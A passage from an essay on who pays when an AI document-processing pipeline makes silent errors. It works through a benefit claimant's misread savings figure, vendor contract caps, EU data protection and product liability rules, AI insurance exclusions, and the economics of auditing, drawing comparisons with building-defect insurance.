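British building owners can buy latent-defect insurance, which pays for repairs without the owner having to sue the builder. Under some policies, inspectors visit the site during construction to check the structural parts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. SOCOTEC's *What is Inherent Defects Insurance?* describes a similar service that begins with a review of the design. SOCOTEC sells these inspections, but it is hard to dispute its main argument that a fault costs less to fix before completion than after.

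An insurer's inspector has a better motive to find faults than a builder checking his own wall, because the insurer loses money if the wall fails. But the inspector has little reason to check anything the policy doesn't cover. Pinsent Masons notes that policies typically cover only the load-bearing structure and the outer shell, so nobody inspects the wiring for the insurer.

Few owners bought such policies in the 1990s. The lawyer Hanson blames narrow cover, high premiums payable up front, and start dates that often fell after the period when most defects appear. Owners who did buy tended to doubt the builder's finances. Insured buildings may therefore have had weaker builders to begin with, which makes it hard to measure whether the insurance improves quality.

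The rest of the evidence is thin too. Sweden made insurance against building defects compulsory for new housing in 1993. The Swedish Government's *Avskaffande av den obligatoriska byggfelsförsäkringen* (2011) records that critics had questioned the insurers' terms and how much they paid out compared with their premium income. The government proposed scrapping the requirement in *Avskaffande av den obligatoriska byggfelsförsäkringen och ny lag om färdigställandeskydd* (2014), and parliament agreed.

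The consultancy EPS (2025) found that liability for defects makes flats in the United States more expensive to build for sale than for rent. The extra cost is partly insurance and partly outside review of the work. Liability therefore leads builders to pay for inspection, but EPS did not measure whether the buildings had fewer faults.

Cost is also among the most common barriers to repair for owners, according to the Victorian Government (2025) in Australia, which put the average bill for defects other than cladding at A$180,000 a building. Of the affected buildings, 78% were less than ten years old, so a French-style rule would have covered most of these defects. However, the inspectors concentrated on façades, so that share may not hold for faults deeper inside.

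### One wrong figure and four parties

In the example of the benefit claimant, the pipeline recorded her savings of €1,600 as €16,000, so the office refused her claim. She discovered the mistake six months later, after losing €4,800 in benefits, at €800 a month, and paying €250 in overdraft charges. The office bought its pipeline from a software vendor, which rents the model inside it from a developer.

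**The model developer** owes the vendor only what it promised in their contract, which is usually very little. According to Reworked, a site about workplace technology, every major provider disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate and excludes consequential losses. Providers typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. To recover anything, the vendor would have to prove that the developer broke the contract, and a misread figure doesn't break it if the developer supplies the service "as is".

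**The software vendor** has a contract with the office. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares AI contracts with ordinary online software contracts, using data from the contract-rating company TermScout. Of the AI vendors, 88% capped their liability, not far above the usual 81%. But only 17% of AI contracts included a warranty that the product would work as its documentation described, compared with 42% of the others. Without that warranty, the office may have trouble proving a breach.

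The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) also puts the usual cap on a vendor's liability at 12 months' fees. If the vendor charges two cents a letter and the office processes 25,000 letters on 250 days a year, the cap is €125,000. A fault that sent 1,000 payments of €500 to the wrong people could cost the office €500,000, four times the cap.

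**The office** owes the claimant a correct decision. On appeal she has to prove only that she had €1,600, not how the error arose. The office then pays the missing €4,800. The €250 is harder to recover. One route is EU data protection law, under which she must prove that the office broke the law, that she suffered damage and that the breach caused it. The law requires reasonable steps to keep data accurate, so an inaccurate record is not automatically a breach. If the office regularly samples its letters, it has some evidence of those steps to show a court.

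If there was a breach, the office avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. Heuking's *Update Data Protection No. 181* notes that the office cannot simply blame a person under its control. The same probably applies to a model the office chose to install.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar mistake in June 2024. A German tax adviser had posted a tax return to its clients' old address. The court held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. The clients had to prove damage, although a well-founded fear that strangers had seen their data could count as damage.

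Data protection law also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, but courts disagree about outputs that one organisation produces and another acts on. The Bayreuth regional court's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) treats a credit score as an automated decision if a lender's choice depends heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. The Bamberg regional court awarded €1,000 over such a score in *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025). The Munich appeal court, however, held in *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025) that producing a score is purely internal and does not in itself affect the person. The owner of a hidden component would make the same argument about an extracted value or an urgency flag.

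The caps bind the companies that agreed to them, not the claimant. The new EU law in the last row of the table lets her claim directly against the vendor or the developer.

| Who claims from whom | Duty | What the claimant must prove | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor from developer | Whatever the contract promises | Breach of a term, and loss | No accuracy warranty; 12 months' fees |
| Office from vendor | Whatever the contract promises | Breach of a term, and loss | Few performance warranties; 12 months' fees |
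| Injured person from office | A correct decision and reasonable care over data | The true figure; for compensation, also a breach, damage and cause | None by contract |
| Injured person from vendor or developer | A product as safe as people may expect | A defect, damage of a listed kind, and cause | None by contract, but purely financial loss does not count |

### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

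The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Older products remain covered by a 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

EU countries have to write the new rules into national law by the same date, and most were late. In August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill on 4 December.

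Software now counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. A model inside a pipeline can count as a component. If a defect in that component made the pipeline defective, the model's developer is then liable alongside the vendor. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the vendor's design. For example, if the vendor's software passed on only the first page of a letter, the vendor alone would be liable.

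The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) adds that information is not a product. A vendor might argue that "€16,000" is mere information. That argument looks weak, because the preamble refers to the content of files such as e-books, whereas the wrong figure came from running the software.

The claimant's bigger problem is the type of loss. The Directive covers injury, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of private data, but it covers financial loss only when it follows from one of these. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade publication ActuIA, makes the same point about AI agents that use customers' bank logins. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their logins to an agent will bear the losses.

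For the letter pipeline, the results would probably be as follows:

| Error | Harm | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Savings recorded as €16,000 | Six months without benefit | No, the loss is purely financial |
| The same | A depression that a doctor diagnoses | Yes, if she can prove the cause |
| Two digits swapped in an account number | A stranger receives the payment | No, the loss is purely financial |
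| Wrong address in a case file | The office's record is corrupted | No, the office uses the data professionally |
| Medical letter sent to the wrong house | A neighbour learns of an illness | No, but data protection law may help |
| Plea for help not flagged | The writer comes to serious harm | Possibly, if she can prove a defect and its cause |

The urgency flag fits the Directive best. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The vendor could reply that no flag catches every urgent letter and that its documentation stated a recall of 80%. The letter's writer would also have to show that someone would have stepped in if the flag had worked.

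### Getting the evidence in time

A claimant outside the office can't see how a pipeline works, so the Directive shifts some of the burden of proof to the defendant. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the logs that link each value to a version of the component. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

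Some of these presumptions are hard to apply to silent errors. A wrong figure in the correct format is hardly an obvious malfunction, and a model that falls outside the AI Act's high-risk duties can breach few mandatory rules. The claimant can instead argue that technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but she must then show that a defect, or its link to her harm, is likely.

The disclosure rule may also discourage vendors from measuring their error rates. It covers only evidence the defendant has, so a vendor that never measured its error rate has no damaging audit to disclose. Lawyers once advised councils against sending their own inspectors to building sites for a similar reason. A court could hold the lack of checks against the vendor, but the Directive does not require it to.

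An injured person has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Her right generally ends ten years after the product reached the market, whatever she knew, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. If a vendor releases a pipeline in January 2027, it misreads a figure in 2035 and the harm comes to light in 2038, the ten-year limit has already passed, though the error is only three years old. Only a substantial modification to the pipeline restarts the ten-year period. French builders' liability also lasts ten years, but a building is finished when that period starts, whereas the pipeline processes new letters throughout.

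### The directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. Such claims can cover purely financial loss where national law allows it, so the directive might have helped with errors that the product rules leave out. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

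*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is divided over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the benefit claimant would not get repaid under the AI Act. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system.

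### What insurers will cover

Many companies may already have insurance for AI errors without knowing it, because older policies don't mention AI and so don't exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were showing strong interest in the exclusions, but nobody yet knew how many had adopted them. The law firm Fenwick compares the change with cyber risk, which insurers first covered silently, then excluded, then covered under separate policies.

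The ISO exclusions deal with injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. They would make little difference to a payment that went to the wrong account, since general liability policies rarely cover purely financial loss. Vendors normally insure against customers' financial losses with a separate errors-and-omissions policy. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies, which applies even when a policyholder fails to notice content that came from someone else's AI. A vendor whose policy has that exclusion would probably have no cover for the misread savings.

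It is also unclear whether an extractor counts as generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* distinguishes AI that processes data from AI that creates new content such as text. An extractor processes data, but one that runs on a language model does so by generating text. The owner should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy treats its pipeline as generative AI.

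The newsletter *ISO Makes AI Excludable* predicts that AI risks will move into cyber insurance, technology errors-and-omissions policies and specialist AI cover. Some specialist insurers test what they insure. Armilla, whose policies are backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before covering it and pays if the model's performance later falls below the assessed level. This is similar to inspecting a building before insuring it. So far, there is little sign that insurers routinely sample a customer's own letters.

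Insurers also have few past claims to learn from. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited by Insurance Journal, found that AI lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but most concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. If misread fields seldom lead to claims, insurers cannot use claims history to identify carefully run pipelines, and have little reason to charge less for insuring them.

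### People who never find out

The case for liability is that it makes assurance worth paying for, without a regulator having to prescribe each check. Whether it works depends on how much of the harm returns to the company as a bill. Let *c* be the daily cost of checking, *n* the number of harmful errors the checks prevent each day, *h* the average harm from each, and *q* the share of that harm the company would otherwise have to pay for. Checking saves the company money only if

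*c* < *nhq*

Suppose a daily audit costs €150 and prevents ten errors that would each cost someone €100. It is worth doing, because it prevents €1,000 of harm. But if 30% of the victims notice, half of those make a claim and the law covers half of their loss, the company pays for only 7.5% of the harm (*q*). The audit then saves the company €75 in claims, which is less than it costs. Savings on claims would justify the audit only if *q* were above 15%.

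A building defect often shows up as a crack or a leak, and the owner has a valuable property to protect. Visible AI errors can also reach court. In May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued an injunction over false AI summaries in search results, which anyone could read. But someone whose plea for help was not flagged does not know that messages were being flagged, so a longer deadline for bringing a claim does not help her.

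In theory, courts could make up for the missing claims by multiplying damages in the successful ones, here by about 13 (1/0.075). The Court of Justice has ruled that out for data protection, where compensation may not exceed the damage. Group claims can help when many people have suffered small losses, but somebody has to discover the fault first.

A contract can make the vendor pay for errors that nobody has complained about, which gives it a reason to reduce them. Mack suggests linking warranties to measured performance, with credits for the customer when the product falls short. Suppose the vendor charges €10,000 for a month's 500,000 letters and promises that at most 1% of values will be wrong. An independent clerk checks 3,000 random values and finds 60 wrong, or 2%. Even with a design effect of 2, the true rate is almost certainly above 1%. The extra percentage point represents 25,000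 wrong values, and a deduction of ten cents for each takes €2,500 off the bill.

That money goes to the office, not to the people whose records were wrong. To compensate them, the office would have to rerun the old letters, identify the people affected and notify them. Each notice could prompt a claim against the office, so liability alone gives it a reason to keep quiet.
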